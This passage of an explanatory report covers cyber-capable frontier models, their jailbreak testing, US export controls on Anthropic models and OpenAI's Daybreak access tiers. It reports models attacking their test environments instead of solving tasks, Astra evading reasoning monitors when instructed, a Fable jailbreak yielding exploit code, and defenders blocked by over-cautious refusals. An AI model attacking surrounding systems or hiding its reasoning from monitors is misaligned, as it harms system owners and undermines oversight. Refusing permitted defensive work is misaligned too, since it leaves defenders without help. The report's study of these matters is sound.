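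The image library's own team does fairly well under these rules. Fable can find the flaw, suggest a fix, and in some cases write an input that demonstrates the problem, but it doesn't give the team a working exploit.

Astra's public version seems stricter about demonstrating attacks. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits, which show that an attack is possible, and in OpenAI's test it completed only 2.4% of such requests. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives secure code review as an example of what the model would do at launch. OpenAI also blocks users outside its trusted access programme from doing large-scale automated vulnerability research or building exploit chains.

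### How Astra came to be rated Critical and released

OpenAI first warned about Astra on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability. It paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and encryption of the model's parameters. It also began monitoring every use in which Astra acted through software tools.

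OpenAI's other pause that summer, made for separate reasons, followed the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI halted some of its training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to strengthen the systems that isolate models from the outside world. It held back larger training runs for Astra's successors for longer, and restarted the biggest on 28 August.

By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold. Some of its best evidence came from tests in which experts supervised the model but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. It took 29 hours to produce an exploit chain against a browser. The experts then noticed that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a hardened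 operating system, Astra turned an ordinary user's access into full control within 12 hours.

Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, obtained less clear-cut results. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-days affecting browsers, phones and cloud databases. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's definition of Critical requires success against hardened targets, so the rating rests largely on the company's own experiments. Rating the model too high would err on the side of caution, because the Critical level brings stricter requirements.

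On 3 September OpenAI began the general release, after its leadership judged the safeguards sufficient. A small group of testers got access for advanced security work. OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, classed the release as a hazard, meaning that harm was plausible but none had been reported. The entry was made on the day of release, which left little time for any harm to be reported.

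### How well the safeguards resist misuse

Both companies have paid outsiders to attack their safeguards and have published most of the results themselves. Testers look mainly for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden requests with little adjustment, because an attacker with one could use the model almost as if it had no safeguards.

| Model | Who tested the safeguards | Outcome |
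|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty, over 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Fable 5 | The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, in a brief test | Progress towards a universal jailbreak |
| Fable 5.1 | Trajectory Labs, about 74 hours and 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak and no complete exploit from Fable alone; four sessions produced an exploit with help from a weaker model |
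| Fable 5.1 | 10a Labs, over 6,700 prompts | No output that an attacker could weaponise |
| Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan, with an automated attacker | No working exploit in 24 scenarios; useful answers to 2 of 200 questions |
| Astra | Four private firms | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria |
| Astra | OpenAI, with automated attackers | New jailbreaks that produced help with exploits; OpenAI then added countermeasures |

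These results are good, and better than one would expect from a single layer of refusals. They are hard to compare because the testers had different tasks and access, and defined success differently. OpenAI's in-house attackers could read the model's reasoning and the company's safeguard policies, an advantage criminals don't have. OpenAI estimates that one part of this search used 200,000 GPU-hours, not counting the computing used by the attacking programs.

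A bug bounty with no successes also cannot, on its own, rule out success by a small, determined group. If testers find universal jailbreaks at random and at a steady rate, 1,000 hours without one is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a rate of about one every 330 hours. Ten people working eight hours a day would put in 330 hours in just over four days. Real attackers would face additional obstacles, since Anthropic can ban their accounts and fix weaknesses it notices, but AISI had made progress in a short time.

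Anthropic thinks a complete defence against universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. It grades a jailbreak by how much ability it adds, how many tasks it works on, how easily an attacker can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. The company has found no critical jailbreak for Fable 5 or 5.1. But its example of a critical jailbreak is universal and easy to find and weaponise, so a powerful one that a skilled group worked hard to find and kept to itself might get a lower grade and still do serious damage.

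Most of the reported improvement in Astra's safeguards is in the model's own refusals. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning monitor, which reads answers and blocks the dangerous ones, performed about as well as GPT-5.5's in offline tests. Astra is much better at hacking than GPT-5.5, so each failure of the monitor could now do more harm.

### How often they block legitimate work

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it believes are harmless. In its post on restoring access to Fable 5, Anthropic calls this a "safety margin", which means a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing this would annoy users.

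Anthropic said at launch that Fable's safeguards fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers all users and all restricted subjects, and most people never ask about hacking, so a security engineer cannot tell from it how often Fable will block her work. If 4% of sessions were security work and Fable blocked all of them, the average could still be under 5%.

Anthropic ran a more useful test for version 5.1. It sampled real security-related traffic from older Claude models, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions, and counted how many each model's safeguards would block. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. Some defenders may therefore get more done with a less capable model. Anthropic recommended Opus 5, with verified access, to people whose security work was blocked on Fable.

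Anthropic measured the 60% fall in cyber blocks from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 in early testing across its own applications. The drop could mean fewer false alarms or more missed attacks. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would make the drop a gain for defenders, but both claims come from the company itself.

OpenAI has published less to help defenders judge Astra. It reports that the model refuses harmless requests less often than its predecessors, but that test covered all subjects, not just cybersecurity, and left out the classifiers, which can block an answer even when the model does not refuse. Before the release, OpenAI acknowledged that it expected the safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted.

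Outside evidence is limited and less favorable. In August, before Fable 5.1 and Astra came out, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models from several companies, but it gave no percentage.

Even an accurate false-positive rate would understate how much the safeguards hinder defenders, because Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only when the classifier stops something it was not meant to stop. The classifier is meant to stop the penetration tester's request, so Anthropic would count that block as a success even though her contract makes the work legal.

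### Can safeguards make a Critical model fit for release?

OpenAI claims that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. Fable is only indirect evidence for this claim. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 on the lower level of its own two-level scale, where a model still needs human input to complete a large attack, though the company says the model is getting closer to the upper level. The two companies define their levels differently, so the ratings do not prove that Astra is better at hacking. But Anthropic has not claimed that a model on its upper level would be safe to sell.

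OpenAI's public release of Astra helps with programming, science and office work, but offers very little of the ability that earned the Critical rating. Criminals who ask Astra directly for an exploit will nearly always fail. To do better, they need a jailbreak that gets past several layers of checks without making the model less capable, and they have to keep using it without losing their accounts, while most of them have easier ways to make money.

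The most capable attackers, such as state intelligence services, are a harder case because they can spend months looking for a jailbreak and would keep a working one secret. The published tests were all short by comparison. Even if the safeguards work millions of times, one reusable failure could give an attacker exploits for very widely used software. OpenAI therefore needs failures to be hard to repeat and quick to detect, as well as rare. It has published much more about how rare they are than about how quickly it would detect one.

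Astra might also do damage without a malicious user, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented that incident. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the same evaluation, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for similar behaviour in public use, but the monitors run while the model works, so harm can occur before they intervene. OpenAI also found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and can sometimes evade the monitors when testers instruct it to.

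The clearest refutation of OpenAI's claim would be a jailbreak that let ordinary accounts repeatedly produce exploits for unknown flaws in hardened systems without reducing the model's skill. A serious attack that someone carried out with the public version would also refute it, particularly if OpenAI learned of the attack from the victim. So would a case in which Astra broke into a stranger's systems on its own and the monitoring failed to stop it in time. A screenshot of Astra writing simple malware would not refute the claim, because the claim concerns severe harm and many weaker models can write such malware too.

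Outsiders may have trouble recognising such evidence. An exploit usually carries no sign of which model helped write it, so investigators would need OpenAI's records to trace it. If a customer has zero data retention, those records may not exist.

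## The US government's restriction of Claude Mythos 5 and its say over admission

The US government overrode Anthropic's division of customers between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after it began. In a letter Anthropic received on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department, which regulates American exports, barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic then switched them off for everyone. On 26 June, Commerce cleared a list of US organisations to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. The government still has a say in who gets Anthropic's least restricted models, though it now relies mainly on the company's agreement.

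### The order and who it cut off

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to share either model with any foreign national anywhere, and risked criminal and civil penalties if it shared them without one. "Foreign national" covered everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, as well as organisations incorporated abroad. Allies were not exempt, and The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) lists Canada, France, Germany, the UK, Japan and Italy among the countries affected.

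On these terms, US citizens could have kept using both models. Anthropic cut them off because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. This explanation is plausible for Fable, which anyone could buy. Mythos 5 had far fewer users, about 50 organisations according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. But a large American bank employs many foreigners, and Anthropic would have breached the order if a French engineer on a work visa in the bank's New York office had sent the model a single question.

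Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that its other models were unaffected, so Glasswing's members presumably kept access to the older Mythos Preview. GovCon Wire, citing the news site Nextgov/FCW, reported that parts of the US government's own National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, also lost access to Mythos 5. A US official said that the NSA had obtained its access through Glasswing.

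### What prompted the order

The letter that suspended Mythos 5 also suspended Fable 5, which was unavailable from the evening of 12 June until 1 July. But the incident behind the letter involved only Fable. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable past its safeguards so that it identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon is a Glasswing partner, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, so officials had reason to take its warning seriously.

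The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents the government's case as described by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the finding narrow and the flaws minor and already known. It later reported that all eight other models it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

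If that comparison is accurate, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and its statement on the day of the order mentioned the discovery of flaws but not the exploit code. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* calls the company's defence an argument from incremental risk, and contrasts it with the view that a dangerous capability justifies control no matter who else has it. The second view is a better reason to restrict Mythos 5, which Anthropic says is unusually good at exploiting flaws, than to recall Fable over a task that weaker models can do.

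Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that enforces export controls. At a congressional hearing reported by S&P Global (2026) in July, he would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce office that tests AI models, as the body that makes such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the original and later safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That view is hard to reconcile with an emergency ban, although CAISI may have reached it only after 12 June.

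A jailbreak of Fable is also an odd reason to take Mythos 5 from vetted organisations, which already had it with fewer safeguards. Officials may also have been worried about partners' links to China. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the government was concerned about Mythos partners with close links to the country, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, but does not present this as a reason for the June letter.

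### How an export control reaches a model on a server

A customer in Paris who uses Mythos types a question and receives an answer. The model's parameters stay on Anthropic's servers, so it isn't obvious that Anthropic has exported anything.

Under American deemed-export rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is legally treated as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without public consultation, by sending it an "is informed" letter. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China before Commerce sent one to Anthropic. This was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

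Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things such a control might cover. The first is the model's parameters, which are the clearest case because they are the technology itself. But ordinary customers never receive the parameters, so controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, including some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. The second is particular answers, on the theory that instructions for building a cyberweapon are themselves controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to catch them. The third and broadest is any use of the running model, which would be treated as an export.

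The government needed something close to the broadest reading, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a considerable stretch. BIS has said that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release, and that cloud computing is a service outside the rules. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled person can, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means sending the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay responds that distillation resembles reconstructing source code, which the rules already allow.

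The provisions Lutnick cited also fit the case awkwardly. One covers military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but he applied it to foreigners from every country. The other lets the government set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Commerce might have had a stronger legal basis if model parameters had been on its standing list of controlled items. A Biden administration rule had created a category for them, but Trump's BIS rescinded the rule in May 2025.

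Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face, but he wrote that the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard essay, written with access to the letter, is more sceptical. In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely. This suggests that many lawmakers doubted the existing rules covered remote use. Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never decide whether they were legal.

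### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again and cleared more than 100 US companies and government agencies, named in an annex, to use Mythos 5. He exempted their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own, from the licence requirement. Access then depended more on a user's employer than on nationality, so a French engineer at a cleared American bank could use Mythos 5 but one at a bank in Paris could not.

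Lutnick did not mention Fable in that letter, but he lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), citing a copy of the 30 June letter seen by Reuters, lists what he said Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks in the models and deal with them
- work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models
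- tell the government about malicious activity

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. But the classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, so the settlement also inconvenienced ordinary programmers.

| Who | From 12 June | From 26 June | From 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's public users | No access | No access | Access from 1 July |
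| US organisations on Commerce's list, with their foreign staff | No Mythos 5 | Cleared for Mythos 5 | Cleared for Mythos 5 |
| Other Mythos 5 partners, in the US and abroad | No Mythos 5 | No Mythos 5 | No licence needed, but Anthropic still arranging access with the government |
| Anthropic's foreign staff | Barred from both models | Cleared for Mythos 5 | Cleared for both models |

The government still had influence over who could use Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended. Foreign partners did not get access back automatically. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government to widen access for its domestic and international partners, and gave no date.

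### What the government still does

The US government is most directly involved in admission to the Specialized Access tier, the least restricted of the three in Anthropic's verification programme. Anthropic reviews every application for this tier "in collaboration with the US government", according to its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). It sets no target time for these reviews, whereas it aims to answer applicants for the lowest tier in two days. Its description of the tier does not name an agency or explain what happens if the company and the government disagree about an applicant. Existing Glasswing members did not need the new review for models they already used, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders*.

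Government testers also see some models before the public does. Anthropic worked with the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) to attack Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. In June it promised American evaluators expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to help them. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) reported in April that the company had given GPT-5.4-Cyber to CAISI and AISI to assess its abilities and safeguards. Testing a model does not entitle a country to use it, however. The order covered the UK even though AISI had helped to test Fable 5.

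American agencies use these models as well as test them. In April, before any of these restrictions, the Treasury was seeking access to Mythos to look for flaws in its own software, according to the Miami Herald. The NSA later had access to Mythos 5. The agencies on Lutnick's June list regained access to the model before any foreign partner did.

### Whether any law requires the tiers

Neither the export rules nor the main executive order directs developers to sort their customers into tiers. President Trump signed the order on 2 June, a week before Fable's launch. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), it directed the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, to set classified tests of AI models' hacking ability and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". It also called for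 a voluntary framework, due by 1 August, under which developers could give the government a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), by the law firm Alston & Bird, notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to require licences or advance clearance.

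Ten days later the administration used export law to impose a licence requirement anyway. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the order's voluntary route. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had already concluded that developers needed the government's permission to release a frontier model. That overstates the law but fairly describes the incentives, because if a company declines to cooperate, the government can impose a licence requirement by letter, effective the same day.

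The government has also influenced who gets access without issuing a formal order. In June, at the government's request, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 and limited it to a small group of vetted partners, CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

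### The case for a government role

A developer can check an applicant's registration, certificates and references, but it cannot read classified reports about who controls the applicant. If American intelligence had good evidence that the South Korean telecommunications company had links to China, Anthropic could easily have missed those links. The evidence is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether excluding the company was justified.

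Supporters of a government role also don't trust companies to judge their own products. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that control over use makes AI firms gatekeepers of strategically important technology, although their commercial incentives may not match the public interest. Sacks was harsher, accusing Anthropic of putting its consumer model ahead of safety. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases. Two days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

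Anthropic and Amodei were asking for a process set out in statute, with safeguards against political favouritism. The June order had neither. Kessler confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licence applications, did not have to approve the order. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House foreign affairs committee, complained that the administration increasingly makes policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to all. This weakens the argument from accountability, because voters cannot hold officials responsible for criteria they have never seen. Congress could at least summon Kessler and question him, whereas an organisation rejected by Anthropic alone cannot count on anyone questioning the company.

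### The case against

Critics suspected that politics had shaped the order. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right. However, the limits on GPT-5.6 put pressure on Anthropic's main rival in the same month, which suggests that officials were not only pursuing Anthropic. Officials had also asked Anthropic to act voluntarily before they ordered it to. Favouritism is still a risk because there is no published standard for when a company's model will be restricted or restored.

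The order also took tools from defenders. Over 80 people from the security industry, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick in an open letter to withdraw it, Cyber Security News reported. CEPA, a think tank, argued that a measure meant to stop attackers had hurt defenders and helped Chinese competitors. Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser, writing in Lawfare, contend that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading and that the United States should regulate it better at home. Losing access for 18 days probably did limited harm to organisations that still had Mythos Preview or other models. A longer loss would do more harm, particularly to a team halfway through fixing flaws that Mythos 5 had found.

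For allied governments, the episode was a warning about dependence on American AI. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that the Commerce Department can still withdraw access whenever it chooses. On 1 July the European Commission still hoped to get Mythos through Glasswing, and its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted trusted partners to help set the controls instead of having them imposed. In the British House of Lords, Baroness Kidron asked whether reliance on American companies had become a national security weakness. In reply, the government stressed building British strengths that other countries could not do without.

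A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at the AI company Cohere, expects governments to work with American suppliers when they can and build their own alternatives otherwise. Those alternatives would need to find the same flaws, and building them takes time and money that most countries don't have. Other countries would remain dependent even if Washington had no say in admission, because a hospital in Lyon or Leeds would still have to wait for a company in San Francisco to decide whether to give it access.

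## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI began taking applications for its Trusted Access for Cyber programme on 5 February 2026, before Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which ordinary companies had no way to apply for at the time. OpenAI has since changed the access levels and models several times. It now uses "Daybreak" for its security products and "Trusted Access" for the rules on who may use them. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on OpenAI's general-purpose models, while Daybreak Red offers models trained for security work. The newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, went to selected Red customers on 5 November.

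### Identity checks and a model for the highest tiers

OpenAI opened the programme alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. It expected the model's new safeguards to hinder some legitimate work. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) presents the pilot as a way to reduce this friction for people who verify their identity. Individuals completed an automated identity check. Researchers who wanted a more permissive model could express interest in a separate, invitation-only programme. OpenAI still required verified users to follow its usage policies and prohibited data theft, malware and unauthorised testing.

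In April OpenAI set out to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added GPT-5.4-Cyber for the highest tiers. This model refused fewer requests and could reverse engineer compiled programs, which means working out what they do without their source code. A hospital needs this kind of help to check a program it bought years ago. OpenAI gave the model first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. It warned that customers who had zero data retention or used the model through another company's platform might face limits, because OpenAI would see less of who they were and what they were doing.

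OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says the company wanted to grant access by clear, objective criteria, such as identity verification, and to automate the decisions over time so that small defenders could qualify as well as large ones. OpenAI did not think it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Anthropic had announced its hand-picked list of Glasswing partners a week earlier. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted the two companies, describing OpenAI as less concerned with restricting what models can do than with verifying who uses them.

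However, the first participants OpenAI named look a lot like Anthropic's. Five of the 17 (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks) were also launch partners of Glasswing, and eight were large financial firms. OpenAI supported some smaller security firms with grants from a $10 million pool of credits for its models, and the first recipients were Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits. Large firms therefore got access early, though we can learn little from this list about the thousands of individuals OpenAI hoped to admit.

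### The three levels of GPT-5.5

In May OpenAI divided access to GPT-5.5 into three levels: the default model, the same model with Trusted Access, and a more permissive model called GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the differences with a known flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites.

The user first asks for a working exploit and instructions. The default model's safeguards flag the request, or the model declines and offers something safer, such as a scanner that looks for affected versions. With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 builds a deliberately vulnerable server, writes an exploit for it and documents both. The user then asks the model to try the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declines and offers to help check systems that the user's organisation owns, but GPT-5.5-Cyber writes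 a tool to attack the named site and collect the output, and tests the tool on the local server.

The middle level thus allows a demonstration on a private copy, and the top level allows an attack on a running system. The middle level suits the image library's team, who can crash their own software. The penetration tester needs the top level because her client wants to know whether its real machines are vulnerable.

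At first, GPT-5.5-Cyber was hardly better at hacking than GPT-5.5. OpenAI had trained it mainly to refuse fewer requests. The company offered it as a limited preview to defenders of critical infrastructure and recommended ordinary GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access to most teams. On 22 June, OpenAI released what its *Daybreak* (2026) calls the full version. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that this version was more capable and more permissive, but still available only to vetted security companies and researchers.

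Trail of Bits, one of the grant recipients, describes using the model in *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026). The firm had it test zlib, a widely used compression library, by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of odd inputs to make it fail. The model soon found a real crash, but recorded it as unreachable because it would require an extraordinarily unlikely set-up. It later found several more serious problems without human help. The firm gives much of the credit to its strict rules about what counted as a finding, and warns that an agent without such rules will confidently produce large numbers of worthless findings. Similar rules would help maintainers who already receive too many reports, though this is one project by a firm that OpenAI supports.

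### What Blue and Red offer

OpenAI replaced these levels on 10 August with Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. It recommends Blue as the starting point for most defenders and offers Red to teams whose authorised work includes attacking systems.

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Model | General-purpose models: GPT-5.6 Sol at launch, later also GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with further approval |
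| Main permitted work | Finding vulnerabilities, reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents, checking patches | Advanced vulnerability research, proving that exploits work, penetration testing, red teaming |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations doing authorised security work | The same, but with separate approval for Red |
| Evidence | Proof of identity, intended use, legal attestations | The same, plus a need for advanced work |
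| Account controls | Physical security key for individuals | Also enforced single sign-on for organisations; for GPT-6 Cyber, approved network addresses by default |

In August, Red's model was better than Blue's at some tasks and worse at others. On OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol at turning known flaws into exploits and at finding new flaws and judging their severity. But Sol did better on a test of finding and reporting flaws, apparently because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. Sol also did best on ExploitBench, the harder exploit test based on Chrome's V8 engine, when OpenAI limited each attempt to the standard 300 turns, though the gap narrowed at 600 turns.

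Blue's model also had a much larger context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once). OpenAI's developer pages, *Daybreak Blue* and *Daybreak Red*, listed 1,050,000 tokens for Blue in September and 400,000 for Red. A product team with a large codebase and no need for exploits might therefore have been better off with Blue even if it qualified for Red.

### Whether Blue removes safeguards or adjusts them

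Press accounts differ on Blue's guardrails. The Hacker News (2026) describes models with guardrails tailored to defensive work, then quotes OpenAI as saying that Blue "removes those guardrails". The Stack reported that OpenAI had disabled some of its security controls.

Both descriptions come from OpenAI's post *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). OpenAI first says that Blue has "safeguards tailored to authorized defensive security work", and a few paragraphs later that it removes guardrails. These guardrails are the system-level safeguards that screen cybersecurity requests in OpenAI's ordinary products. The model's trained refusals are separate and stay in place under Blue. OpenAI says that even without the system-level safeguards, Sol will refuse some highly dual-use requests, such as penetration testing a live system.

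So Blue removes one layer of protection and keeps others. "Adjusts" is a fair word for what it does to the safeguards as a whole. OpenAI calls them "calibrated" on its developer page and promises "more precise safeguards" on its help pages, where it also says that its usage policies, access controls and other safeguards continue to apply.

"Removes" may still be a little too strong for the screening layer, because OpenAI may have kept some of its blocks. In May OpenAI said that users with Trusted Access would meet fewer classifier refusals, but that its safeguards would still block credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. The August post doesn't mention those blocks.

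### How often the models comply

OpenAI measured the effect of these choices with an internal test, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. The test measured how often models responded to requests for advanced work, such as exploit chains and ways to bypass a login or turn an ordinary user's access into an administrator's. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests by default and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%.

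Blue made almost no difference because Sol itself refused the requests that the classifiers would have blocked. But 2.0% is a poor measure of how Blue handles everyday defence, since the test consists of the advanced requests that Red is meant for. OpenAI also does not say how many requests it used. If there were 200, the difference between 1.5% and 2.0% would be one answer.

The test also counts a request as completed even if the exploit in the response doesn't work. On ExploitGym, where the exploit has to run, GPT-5.6-Cyber later scored 32.1%, according to OpenAI. The two tests use different tasks, so their results can't be combined to find what share of the model's answers work, but a model can clearly refuse very few requests and still fail often.

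One of OpenAI's sample requests is for a tool that gets past the password prompts on a Mac and decrypts Chrome's cookies, which keep a user logged in to websites. Of the four combinations of model and access that OpenAI compared, only GPT-5.6-Cyber under Red complied. A thief could use the same tool, unchanged, that a red team could use to imitate one. A 95% completion rate helps authorised testers, but it also means that OpenAI depends heavily on admitting the right people.

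### Who gets in

Individual applicants must be at least 18. OpenAI reviews requests before it enables access, considering the applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the risks, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Organisations go through an intake and eligibility review, and governments use a separate application. All users may work only on systems they own, operate, or have explicit permission to test.

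A computer can check a passport, but somebody has to judge whether an applicant will strengthen cybersecurity. A well-known researcher can point to published findings, while a lone administrator protecting one building at a water company has less evidence to offer, even though her need may be greater. OpenAI may well be lenient with such applicants for Blue, but the criterion's wording doesn't require it.

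Users can also lose their approval. After a mistake by OpenAI disrupted some users' access, the company told those it had emailed to reapply under its current requirements, with no guarantee that they would regain access. A tester halfway through a contract could have to finish the job with a model that refuses most of the work.

Most of the account controls protect approved accounts from thieves. Since 1 September, individual members have needed a physical security key, a small device they plug in or tap to log in. Those without one fall back to default access, according to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that promotes such keys. The alliance also says OpenAI was tightening restrictions on high-risk entities and jurisdictions.

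Organisations that use Red must enforce single sign-on, so staff log in through their employer's own system and the employer can cut off someone who leaves by closing one account. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI by default also requires IP allowlisting, so its API accepts requests only from network addresses the customer has registered. Playtech's *OpenAI a creat un AI atât de periculos* also lists multi-factor authentication, a login that needs more than a password, as a requirement.

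These controls would make it hard for a criminal to use a stolen password, but they would not stop an approved tester who decides to attack a system outside her contract, because she already has the key, the login and the right network address. Her legal attestation gives OpenAI grounds to ban her, but OpenAI first has to notice what she is doing.

### What OpenAI monitors

OpenAI's monitoring under Daybreak therefore has to detect both customers who exceed their permission and models that do so on their own. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), the safeguards OpenAI added or strengthened for the model's launch included monitoring for actions outside the user's authorisation, targeted monitoring for new threats, and checks that block high-risk assistance. Even Red customers therefore get a model with some safeguards.

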